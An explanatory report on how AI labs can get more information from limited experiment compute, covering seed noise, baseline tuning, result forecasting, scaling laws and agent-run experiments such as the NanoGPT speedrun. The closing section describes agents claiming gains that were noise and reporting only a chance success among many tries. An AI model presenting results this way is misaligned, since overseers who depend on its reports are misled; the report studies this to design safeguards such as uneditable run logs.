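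Two fixes that need less compute gave smaller gains. Heineman and colleagues tried keeping only the benchmark subtasks with the best signal-to-noise ratios. With just 16 subtasks of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the small models' order was right 2.6 percentage points more often than with the full test. Ten of the 20 subtasks in which other researchers had found many labelling errors were also among the 20 with the worst ratios, so the method may help to find bad questions. Averaging each model's score over its last few checkpoints improved decisions based on the 30-benchmark average by 2.4 points. It also made early stopping safer, since the averaged scores predicted the final order better at almost every point in training.

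None of these fixes requires more training, but someone has to work out which benchmarks are informative for each kind of experiment. AI labour could do that routinely.

### Fair baselines

A precise measurement is of little use if the comparison is unfair. If a researcher tries several settings for the new method but only the default for the old one, even two identical optimisers will seem to differ. If five settings are equally good, the best of five runs will beat a single run by an average of 1.16 times the seed noise. The gap is larger if the default is a poor choice.

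*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* reports that much of the research on optimisers used a poorly tuned baseline. Many papers compared a new optimiser with AdamW, the standard one, but took AdamW's learning rate from OpenAI's published recipe for GPT-3. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing only that learning rate made AdamW about twice as fast at reaching a given loss. Papers had claimed speedups of about that size for several new optimisers.

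In the re-test, the researchers tuned every optimiser separately. Starting from published settings, they changed one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and stopped when no change did. They did this for six combinations of model size and amount of data, then retuned only the most sensitive settings in larger experiments. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. For models with 1.2 billion parameters, the best were only about 1.1 times as fast.

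Giving both optimisers the same settings isn't fair either. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW but 0.6 for Lion, a similar optimiser, so a shared value would handicap at least one of them. A bug can also spoil a carefully tuned baseline. The original tests of the optimiser Sophia used a well-chosen learning rate for AdamW, but the software did not fully shuffle the training data, which made the best learning rate for AdamW much lower than it would be with proper shuffling. In the re-test, Sophia had no significant advantage for models with fewer than 500 million parameters.

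Careful researchers can still rank optimisers differently. A study from around the same time ranked Mars, a refined version of AdamW, above Muon, but Muon was faster in the re-test. According to the re-test, most of this disagreement comes from batch size, because the other team used much smaller batches, which favour methods that average out noise. A baseline is therefore fair only for a particular setting, and a lab needs one that matches its own hardware and batch size.

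Tuning a baseline uses compute, but a lab can reuse the result. In the optimiser example, testing the old rule at five learning rates with three runs each costs about $40, or $2 per comparison when spread over 20 later comparisons. A weak baseline can lead the lab to spend about $5,000 on a larger test of a useless optimiser.

### Predicting the result without a run

A lab could save even more compute by skipping experiments whose results it can predict. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether language models can make such predictions. They gave the models pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways to get round a model's safety training, without the results. The models had to predict which idea had done better on most of the benchmarks in the paper.

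Wen and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs of ideas and gave it a tool for finding and summarising related papers. On 1,585 newer pairs, it was right 77% of the time. Without the training, it scored about 51%, which they describe as no better than guessing. That is a little harsh, because they asked each question twice with the ideas in a different order and counted inconsistent answers as wrong, so a model that guessed independently each time would have scored 25%.

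The human comparison used 45 pairs on language-processing topics. Five researchers with relevant experience judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each. Their majority vote was right for 22 pairs, no better than a coin toss, while the trained model was right for 29. Taking the most accurate expert on each topic, chosen after the fact, gave 27, only two fewer than the model. On 33 unpublished comparisons, where the model could not have seen the answer, it was right 21 times. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

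Later work shows that the skill doesn't require a large model. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. After training on most of the pairs, a model with 8 billion parameters was right on 77% of the rest, compared with 61% for GPT-5 without this training. An answer counted as right only if the model gave it whichever idea came first. All the training pairs came from language processing, and in other fields the small model's accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as GPT-5's.

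Current models can predict some results without special training. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 288 changes that AI models had proposed and made to programs for eight past data-science competitions. The five models predicted each new score from the task, the old program and its score, and the proposed code. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, predicting the direction of the change correctly 82% of the time. Its predictions explained 49% of the variation in results, although this ranged from 39% to 94% between tasks. The study had no human comparison. The researchers had asked for half of the changes to make the score worse, so the direction was probably easier to predict than it would be for a lab's list of ideas that all seem promising.

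A prediction with an 82% chance of being right still leaves 0.68 bits of uncertainty, so running the experiment would yield about two-thirds as much information as it would without the prediction. Such forecasts are more useful for deciding what to run first. Bansal and colleagues calculate that, if results follow a bell curve, the idea Opus 5.5 ranks highest will on average achieve about 70% of the best idea's gain over the average idea. With 12 ideas to choose from, a lab could get that share of the gain with a twelfth of the compute. But all five models underestimated large changes. Opus 5.5 predicted only about 60% of their true size, so a lab that relied on it to approve compute-intensive runs might turn down its best ideas.

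To screen thousands of ideas, a lab also needs forecasts that use little compute. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a specialised model that predicts both scores and failures more accurately than much larger general models, using less than a tenth of the chip time. Many scores could be predicted from the task alone, without looking at the program. A model can therefore predict scores well overall but still rank ideas for the same task poorly, so a lab should test the ranking separately.

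Even a perfect forecaster could not predict seed noise. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their study, and repeated 24 experiments nine times each to measure the noise. They estimate that a perfect forecaster would still make at least a third as much error as someone who predicted no change from the last score. Models' error is about halfway between the error of that naive forecast and the minimum set by noise.

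### How much could better research taste gain?

Predicting results is part of research taste, the skill of choosing experiments worth running. Researchers disagree about how much research taste can improve. One of Forethought's interviewees argued that many people are already excellent at it, that noise in experimental data limits how good anyone can get, and that past experiments are a poor guide to what to try next. Another comment was that near-optimal design "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do".

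Other interviewees expected large gains. One thought that the value of experiments probably follows a power law, with a few worth far more than the rest, and that abundant labour might help find more of them. Another suggestion was that AI models could read the entire research literature, which no person can do. The interviewees' estimates of the gain from better design ranged from about 10% to fivefold.

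How much a lab gains from choosing experiments well depends on how their value is distributed. Suppose a lab has the compute to run ten of 100 possible experiments. If their values are spread evenly between zero and twice the average, the best ten are worth 1.9 times as much as ten chosen at random. If instead the second-best experiment is worth half as much as the best, the third-best a third as much, and so on, the best ten account for 56% of the total value and are worth 5.6 times as much as ten chosen at random.

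But labs don't choose experiments at random. If their researchers already pick ten experiments that contain 40% of the total value, perfect taste would increase the value they capture by a factor of only 1.4, even with the unequal values. The dispute is therefore about how much of the value good researchers already capture and whether anyone could recognise the best experiments in advance.

The forecasting tests suggest that people do not yet predict results as well as the available information allows. A model given the same ideas predicted results better than a panel of experts. But the experts were judging other people's ideas in a few minutes, and would presumably do better on projects they had worked on for months.

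Jaffe and Sherburn measured taste more directly. Each of their eight tasks was a realistic research problem, such as choosing data for pretraining. The person or model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coder did all the programming so that coding skill would not affect the comparison. Each person or model had 40 hours on one chip. At least two of the 24 human experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. A model that reached that attempt's score in 20 hours instead of 40 would count as having twice the expert's taste.

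Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 by this measure, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so the experts' results on these tasks were not close to the best possible. But the tasks were small and had a clear, fairly noise-free score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of them, the multipliers of two other models fell by about half, although with so few tasks this could be chance. The AI submissions also succeeded by tuning and combining known methods. None of the 540 that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component, and neither did any of the human submissions. If the most valuable experiments are the ones that test new ideas, this study provides little evidence about who would find them.

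Choosing the question seems to be harder for AI models than designing experiments to answer it. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, gave six models recent papers and had them propose five small follow-up experiments each time, predict the results and rank the experiments by how worthwhile they were. A separate AI model then ran all 415, and three AI judges assessed their value. A model's first choice was the most valuable of its five in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking the experiment the model had listed first worked about as well, because the models tended to list obvious ideas first and rank them near the top. The AI judges shared some of this preference, and there was no human comparison.

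More thinking may improve a model's research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep working between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The model often wrote down numerical predictions, set conditions for ending a run early and searched the literature more widely. It used compute 1.38 times as efficiently and cost 53% more money, but the confidence interval for the efficiency gain (0.86 to 2.18) includes no gain.

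Thinking alone may bring diminishing returns. If the values of ideas follow a bell curve, the best of 10 is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, even if the lab can always recognise the best idea. If they follow a power law instead, the best idea keeps getting much better as the pool grows, but the lab still has to recognise it.

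Recognising an informative experiment may depend on having seen many experiments. On this view, researchers develop this taste by watching what works, and it goes out of date as the field moves on. A lab with a million AI researchers and few chips would then have too few results for them to learn from. It could improve their taste only by running more experiments, learning more from each result or making better use of old results.

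Models seem able to learn to predict experimental results from few past runs. Zhao and colleagues found that training on fewer than a thousand recorded runs made a model with 2 billion parameters as good as Claude Opus 5 at predicting loss curves. The results that models predict worst, such as rewards in reinforcement learning and failed runs, are the ones that researchers publish least often. AI companies have far more records of such results than anyone outside, so they may be able to train models to have better judgement about experiments without using much compute on new ones.

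It is less clear how long such training stays useful. The small model that Mule and colleagues trained got 77% of language-processing comparisons right, but less than half of those in other fields. If a new research direction is as unfamiliar to a model as a new field, the lab will have to use compute on exploratory experiments before the model's judgement is much use there.

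## How small can an experiment be and still be trusted?

Exploratory experiments use little compute if they can be done with small models. When training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, compute grows with the square of that number, so model size affects an experiment's compute more than any other design choice. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate that one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million parameters, or 65,536 runs with 4 million.

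A lab that shrinks its experiments to a thousandth of the compute can test a thousand ideas instead of one, but this is useful only if the results carry over to large models. If they don't, more small runs won't help. Suppose a new optimiser beats the old one at 100 million parameters but loses at 3 billion. Repeating the small test with more seeds would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong answer. They need to find out how the gap between the optimisers changes with model size.

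### Extrapolating from several sizes

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss to its size, its training data or the compute that went into it. A simple version is:

loss = floor + A ÷ compute^α

The floor is the loss that would remain no matter how much compute the lab used, because no model can predict every next word. Researchers estimate the floor, A and α by fitting the formula to runs of several sizes. In the invented example below, the floor is 2. Each hundredfold increase in compute removes 50% of the loss above the floor with the old optimiser, but only 46% with the new one.

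| Relative compute | Loss with old optimiser | Loss with new optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.60 | 3.40 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 2.76 |
| 10,000 | 2.40 | 2.41 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.20 | 2.22 |

A researcher who tested only the smallest size would adopt the new optimiser, but one who tested the first two sizes and extrapolated could predict that it would fall behind.

That prediction depends on knowing the floor. If the researcher wrongly put it at 2.2, the same two measurements of the old optimiser would give a predicted loss of 2.31 in the bottom row instead of 2.20, an error more than five times the gap between the optimisers. Small errors in loss also become large errors when converted into compute. Qiu, Chen and colleagues note in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) that α can be as low as 0.05 for language models. A 2% change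 in loss then corresponds to a 40% change in compute (0.02 ÷ 0.05).

Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and successfully predicted the loss of models with 268 million. Predictions for still larger models became unreliable, because fits to different samples of small runs gave very different estimates of the floor, the loss at which the curve levels off as models grow.

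They also found that very small models are harder to tune, which is one reason many researchers distrust them. Only 7.9% of random settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would therefore have a 28% chance of including a good setting for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings per size, they couldn't fit a reliable law. The law was visible with 64 and accurate with 256. Thorough tuning is still practical at these sizes, because trying 256 settings at each of 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters takes about a third of the compute of a single run with a billion parameters.

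As a test, Lourie and colleagues returned to a question that took the field nearly three years to settle. Transformers, the design behind most language models, contain normalisation layers that keep the numbers inside the model in a steady range. The original design put these layers after each block of calculations, while later designs put them before. Using about as much compute as five training runs of a billion-parameter model, the team found that putting them before worked better and made models easier to tune. But extrapolation alone could not settle which design was better. The newer design stayed ahead if both were assumed to have the same floor, but the older one eventually overtook it if each was given its own. The researchers also knew the accepted answer in advance, which made the test easier than a new question would be.

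### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Nobody can try 256 settings on a flagship model, so researchers need rules for adjusting the settings of a small model to suit a large one. The best-known set of rules is μP (maximal update parameterisation). It is designed to make each training step change the output of every layer by about the same amount, however wide the model is.

AdamW, the standard optimiser, changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step. These changes tend to add up, so in a layer with 1,000 inputs and a learning rate of 0.001, one step can shift the layer's output by about 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. With 4,000 inputs, the same learning rate would shift it by about 4, which could make training unstable. Under μP, the researcher divides the learning rate by four to keep the shift at about 1.

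Each optimiser needs its own rule for adjusting the learning rate as a model grows. For Muon, a newer optimiser, Qiu and colleagues derive a learning rate that depends on the ratio of a layer's number of outputs to its number of inputs. If both grow fourfold, the learning rate stays the same. Someone who applied AdamW's rule would set it four times too low and might conclude that Muon doesn't work on large models.

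This may explain a disagreement about whether Muon keeps its advantage over AdamW in larger models. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, the advantage shrank to about 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion parameters, and a scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion. Qiu and colleagues found a steady advantage of about 1.4-fold from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when they scaled the settings correctly, but it quickly vanished when they scaled them incorrectly.

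The first team ran a full sweep to check its settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter model, but only for AdamW, so it may have tuned Muon less well. The two studies also used different amounts of data per parameter, which matters because Muon lost its lead to two other optimisers when small models trained on much more data. Developers have since used Muon to train models with a trillion parameters, which shows that it works at that size but not how much compute it saves.

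μP has limits too. Qiu and colleagues found that the best learning rate for some optimisers still drifted as models grew, and they needed further corrections.

### Reproducing large-model failures in small models

Some problems seem to appear only in large models. For example, training failed in a vision model with 22 billion parameters because the attention scores grew too large. In a transformer, these scores determine how much each part of the input influences each other part. When they become extreme, nearly all the weight goes to a single part.

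Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, reproduced this failure in small models by raising the learning rate. Normalising the quantities used to compute the scores, which had fixed the large model, also fixed the small ones. The team then measured how the scores grew with model size, predicted that a larger model would fail at a learning rate of 0.01, and confirmed the prediction by training one.

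A lab can therefore study some large-model failures without large runs. But Wortsman and colleagues examined only failures that develop slowly, not sudden jumps in the loss, and in the main cases they already knew from large runs what to look for.

### How often small models choose the right data

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how reliably small experiments pick the best training data. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 datasets, 14 model sizes from 4 million to a billion parameters, and three random seeds. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that looked better in small models was also better in the billion-parameter models.

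Ranking datasets using models with 150 million parameters put about 80% of pairs in the right order, with roughly 2% of the compute. Eight methods of fitting scaling laws across model sizes did no better for the same compute. A scaling law can in principle predict that one dataset will overtake another as models grow, which a ranking at one size cannot, but errors in the fits seem to have cancelled out this advantage.

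The accuracy of predictions depended heavily on the benchmark. Small models could predict results on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, with a hundred-thousandth of the compute. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short texts, predictions were little better than chance until the researchers used partly trained full-size models.

How good an 80% success rate is depends on which pairs the small models get wrong. If they mostly confuse datasets that are almost equally good, the mistakes matter little. The target models were also small by current standards. The largest run in the earlier optimiser example, assumed to use 2 × 10²⁵ operations, takes nearly 30,000 times as much compute as the largest runs in DataDecide.

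Some of the errors may come from how researchers set up small runs. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that slightly increasing the learning rate could reverse the ranking of two datasets in a model with 125 million parameters. Each dataset, like each optimiser, has its own best settings, which a lab will tune for the final model anyway.

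Their solution was to train the small models with a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual. With tiny steps, a dataset does well if it pushes the model in a direction that also improves its predictions on other text. Larger steps add side effects that can hide this benefit. The small models learn very little this way, but rankings of 23 datasets based on their results had a correlation above 0.95 with rankings based on tuned billion-parameter models (1 would be a perfect match).

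When training data is repeated, small experiments can mispredict how larger models will behave, and better settings may not fix this. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), models with 35 million parameters learned more from 36 passes through a collection of Wikipedia-derived text than from 24, but at 80 million parameters, 24 passes were clearly better. As the paper points out, nobody could have predicted the reversal by measuring the small models more precisely.

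A small run may also need so little data that it repeats none, while the final run repeats its best sources many times. The developers of Beam, a language model that uses 23 billion parameters for each token, tested changes on models with about 300 million to 6 billion parameters. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), they gave each smaller model proportionally less data, so that it made about as many passes through each source as the final model would.

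Changes to the model are easier to test than changes to the data. Lourie and colleagues argue that, if the data stays the same, two models with equal loss have similar abilities, so researchers can just compare losses. If the data changes, equal loss may no longer mean similar abilities, and researchers need benchmark scores, which are harder to extrapolate. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that, in most cases, benchmark scores did not follow a predictable scaling law.

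Reinforcement learning poses a similar problem, because different methods level off at different scores. One method might climb quickly to 50% and stop there, while another climbs slowly to 60%. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that methods that look better with little compute can be worse with a lot. It recommends fitting a curve to shorter runs to estimate where each method will level off.

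### Gains that appear only at scale

The strongest evidence against relying on small experiments comes from research on past progress. An earlier estimate was that training efficiency improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested in small models many of the innovations behind this improvement, and estimated a total gain of less than 100-fold at that scale.

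They attribute most of the difference to innovations that help large models more than small ones, mainly the switch from LSTMs, an older design, to transformers. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets gives a factor of about 350. A lab that had compared the two designs only in tiny models would have greatly underestimated the transformer's advantage in large ones. Such comparisons might even lead a lab to reject a design that is worse in small models but better in large ones.

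Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that a handful of such innovations could explain much of the measured gain. But Gundlach and colleagues themselves used models with no more than 29 million parameters. Their figure of 350 depends on a long extrapolation, and they acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. If they are right, their experiments show that researchers can sometimes detect a scale-dependent gain with little compute by testing several small model sizes and comparing the slopes.

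Small tests can also miss the main benefit of an innovation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025 in small runs. Better designs cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 3.7, and better data by a factor of 12. They caution that the main value of many design changes was to keep large runs stable and fast, which a small run can't measure. Careful data filtering may matter less for large models, so the same tests could overstate its value.

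The pattern might change if compute stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they kept scaling up. With fixed compute, they might develop algorithms that make better use of small runs.

### Choosing the smallest informative size

Some critics think small experiments contribute little. They argue that tricks that work in small models often fail in large ones, and that a new trick also has to work alongside everything else in the lab's system, so most insight comes from large runs. If they are right, running ten times as many small experiments would produce much less than ten times the progress.

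Published innovations give this view mixed support. Barnett found that about half of the 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed no more compute than training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which would cost around $90 at the chip price in the optimiser example. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training compute. Many of these perform the same calculation faster, so researchers don't have to test whether the model still learns as well. However, Barnett counted only the experiments in the original papers, and confirming that an idea works at scale may have taken far more compute.

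Labs can use small experiments to decide which ideas are worth a large one. Suppose a lab has 1,000 ideas, of which 20 would help its flagship model. It tests its ideas at a thousandth of full size, then at a fiftieth, then at full size, dropping those that fail at each stage.

| Test | Correct verdicts | Ideas tested | Compute, in full-size tests | Good ideas that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80% | 1,000 | 1 | 16 |
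| Medium | 90% | 212 | 4 | 14 |
| Full size | 100% | 34 | 34 | 14 |

The lab finds 14 of the 20 good ideas with the compute of 39 full-size tests. If it had used the same compute to test 39 random ideas at full size, it would have found fewer than one good idea on average. Small experiments can therefore be very useful even if they are wrong a fifth of the time. The example assumes the six missed ideas are no better than the rest. If the best ideas help only at scale, as the transformer's history suggests, those six could be more valuable than the other 14.

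The right size depends on the question. A bug that breaks learning shows up in a model with 4 million parameters, while a method for keeping huge runs stable may need a much larger test. A researcher can start by comparing models with and without the change at two or three small sizes, and stop there if the gap in performance is large and steady. If the gap shrinks as models grow, they need a larger run before adopting the change.

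### Do labs need near-frontier experiments?

The same question comes up in the debate over a software intelligence explosion. More efficient algorithms let a lab train more models of a given ability with the same chips, which seems to loosen the limit on experiments. Sceptics reply that the experiments that matter are those near the frontier. If each one takes 1% as much compute as the largest training run, better algorithms don't increase the number a lab can do.

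Forethought argues that labs might be able to extrapolate from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of their compute. It also argues that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the past decade. If these experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't.

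The second answer is weaker than it looks, because what matters to a lab is its own compute:

number of 1% experiments = experiment compute ÷ (1% of the largest run)

A lab that spent $1 million on its largest run and $10 million on experiments could afford 1,000 experiments at 1% of that run's scale. If it now spends $100 million on its largest run and $1 billion on experiments, it can still afford 1,000 at 1% scale. The total number of such experiments worldwide could have fallen even while the leading labs ran as many as before.

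OpenAI's spending in 2024 fits this explanation. It spent roughly $5 billion on R&D compute, including about $480 million on final training runs. Even if a single run had used all $480 million, an experiment with 1% of its compute would have cost $4.8 million, and half of the remaining R&D money would have paid for about 470 of them. OpenAI may have been able to afford more such experiments in earlier years, when its largest runs probably took a smaller share of its compute. Labs don't publish the sizes of their experiments, so we can't tell from the historical record how well they would manage with only a few large ones.

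The first answer has better support. Barnett estimates that the number of operations behind each innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, while hardware speed roughly doubled. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.1-fold a year in the compute used to train notable models. At those rates, the experiments that introduce an innovation shrink by a factor of about 11 in five years relative to training runs. Researchers seem to be finding new ideas with a smaller share of the compute used in frontier training runs, though these figures leave out the later tests at scale.

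Past progress also happened while labs' total compute was growing. In a software intelligence explosion, a lab would have to progress much faster with the same number of near-frontier experiments, either by learning more from each one or by needing fewer of them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports a statistical estimate that counts such experiments as an input, in which labour and compute are complements.

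### What extra labour could add

Testing an idea at one size is quick to organise, but testing it at four requires four sets of configurations, each tuned separately. Someone also has to match the data repetition and work out how the settings should change with size, which for a new optimiser may mean deriving a new rule like the one for Muon. Researchers often skip this work for ideas that will probably fail. AI labour could do it for every idea, and the extra runs would take little compute if the sizes are small.

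AI research labour could also show how uncertain an extrapolation is. An AI model could fit the curve to many random subsets of the runs and report the range of predictions. If the range at full size included both a gain and a loss, the researcher would know that the small runs hadn't settled whether the change helps at full size. The AI model could then work out which extra run would narrow the range most. Lourie and colleagues derive a formula for dividing a compute budget between runs of different sizes, but have not yet tested it in practice.

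The most useful addition to a lab's archive of experiments might be a record of which small-scale findings held up in larger runs. For each idea, the lab would save the prediction from small runs and compare it with any later result at scale. After a few hundred cases, it might learn, for example, that gains from new optimisers usually shrink by a third, or that small tests of data filtering are wrong a quarter of the time. AI models could also search old experiments for ideas that were tested at both scales.

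As with runs stopped early, the lab would have to test a few randomly chosen rejected ideas at full size to learn how many good ones it misses. Magnusson and colleagues could measure errors in both directions because they trained full-size models on all 25 datasets, including the bad ones. The project took about 820,000 chip-hours, or $1.6 million at $2 an hour. Testing a small sample would take less compute, but AI labour can't replace the runs.

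## Do AI agents already get more out of experiment compute?

Cheap AI labour can improve each experiment or simply launch more of them. Both can speed up research, but launching more may lower the information yield. Suppose a researcher has time to set up ten equally large runs a month and picks ones that yield 1 bit each on average. With AI help they launch 40, and the extra 30 yield 0.3 bits each. The researcher now learns 19 bits a month instead of 10, but the average per run falls from 1 bit to 0.48. This is fine if the extra runs use idle chips. If they take chips from a colleague whose runs yield 1 bit each, the lab learns less overall.

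Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that work such as coding and running an experiment "now costs almost nothing in human time", though it still uses compute. A researcher who no longer has to spend a day setting up a run has less reason to ask whether it is worth doing. Few studies measure compute as well as results, and both are needed to tell whether agents waste more compute on runs that aren't worth doing than they save through better design, bug removal and early stopping.

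### The NanoGPT speedrun

The most detailed public data come from the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants must use eight chips of a fixed type and reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of held-out text, but they can change the model, the optimiser and the software. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 successive records cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

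In an April 2026 note, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, classified human and AI contributions to the speedrun. Early records mostly came from importing or adapting known techniques, while later ones relied more on new ideas. METR later estimated that an invented improvement takes about eight times as much work per 1% of speedup as an imported one.

In July 2026, METR used the speedrun to measure the expenditure horizon of several AI models. This is the budget at which an AI agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. An agent's spending includes both running the model and the chips for its experiments. The agent does better than the human below this budget and worse above it. METR had seen this pattern in its 2024 benchmark RE-Bench, where agents beat human experts on short attempts but fell behind on long ones.

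To estimate how much human labour a speedup takes, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records, which took about 142 hours of work and made training 9.8% faster in total. Combining this with other estimates, METR settled on 16 hours per 1% speedup, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

METR then had six AI models try to improve on a record of about 86 seconds from March 2026. Each could spend up to about $10,000 over five days and run experiments on 32 chips. After testing the results repeatedly, METR credited Claude Opus 4.8 with a speedup of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 with about 1%. Opus 4.8 had an expenditure horizon of $3,300. After spending that much, it had made training about 1.3% faster, about as much as $3,300 of human work would achieve. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, two models from 2025, made no real progress, so their horizons were zero.

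These figures depend heavily on the estimate of human costs.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The $2,500 figure is probably too low, because it leaves out chips and much of the background reading and discussion that led to the ideas. A higher figure would make the agents look better.

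A rough estimate from the same data is that agents used at least ten times as much compute as people for the same progress. The two contributors each spent about $3,000–4,000 on chips to set 25 records between them, or $240–320 per record. The agents spent 70–90% of their money on experiments, so the two best each used roughly $7,000–9,000 of chip time to achieve about as much as one or two human records.

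The true gap may be smaller. One contributor did much of his work on a free online chip, which doesn't appear in his spending. METR also thinks its set-up was inefficient, because agents with constant access to 32 chips had no reason to leave them idle. The contributors had small budgets, funded by themselves or a sponsor, and usually tested ideas on one chip before moving to eight. One told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute".

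In other settings, agents can use compute more efficiently than people. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in Jaffe and Sherburn's test of research taste, where a limit of one chip forced everyone to choose experiments carefully. Opus 5.5 is also newer than the models METR tested on the speedrun. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast progress in abilities relevant to AI research, so the July results may understate what current agents can do.

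The difference is probably also due to how much room was left for improvement. People had already spent almost two years on the speedrun program. When Anthropic releases a model, it runs an easier version of the same exercise, in which the model has to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. As Anthropic points out, the size of the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. Neither 52-fold nor 1.5% is a good estimate of how much an agent would improve a lab's own training software, which experts have already worked on for years.

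### Automated experiment loops

Many agents follow a simple loop. In autoresearch, a program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in 2026, an agent edits the code that trains a small model, trains the model briefly and measures its loss on held-out text. The agent keeps the edit if the loss has fallen and undoes it otherwise, then tries another. The loop can run all night without anyone watching.

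A loop like this can provide very little information per run. If 3% of edits help, learning whether a given edit helped provides only 0.19 bits on average, even without noise. An agent that also studies the logs can learn more from the same run. In the speedrun, GPT-5.5 examined how long each training step took and then rewrote the code that loads data. The contest's maintainer called this the "coolest one" among the agents' ideas. But most of GPT-5.5's roughly 650 versions were different combinations of a few settings.

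Agents can also run a more open-ended project. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents investigated how well a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score ranged from 0%, if the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, to 100%, if it did as well as when it learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. They proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and how to score it.

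If the two researchers worked 40 hours each, the agents put in ten times as many hours and got about four times the result. Anthropic doesn't say how much compute the researchers used, so we can't tell who learned more per unit of compute. The agents' method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-size production models, so some of the agents' compute went into a result that applied only to the small test.

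### How automated experiments mislead

A loop can easily mistake luck for progress. Suppose an agent tries 100 edits that have no effect, and keeps each one that beats the best score so far. Seed noise alone will lead it to keep about four of them. The best score will then be about 2.5 standard deviations better than the program's true average. If the next edit brings a real improvement of one standard deviation, it has only about a 7% chance of beating that score, so the agent will probably reject it.

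METR saw agents in the speedrun pursue apparent improvements that were just noise. It had told the agents to explore with few runs and confirm promising results with eight, and it later ran each claimed improvement at least 40 more times. The logs of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 showed progress, but that progress disappeared when METR reran their final programs.

Labs can limit the cost of repeats by reserving them for the best candidates. Testing 650 versions eight times each takes 5,200 runs, while testing each version once and then repeating the top ten 40 times each takes 1,050. At $2 per chip-hour, 40 repeats of an 86-second run on eight chips cost about $15, but 40 repeats of a $2,400 run would cost $96,000. Loops therefore suit questions that labs can answer with very small runs.

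Selective reporting causes a similar problem. If an agent tests 20 useless changes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent success. If it reports only that one, the reader can't tell how weak the evidence is. The lab's software can record every run, including failures, in a log the agent can't edit, and print the number of attempts next to the result. A researcher can then demand stronger evidence from an agent that tried 650 versions than from one that tried two.

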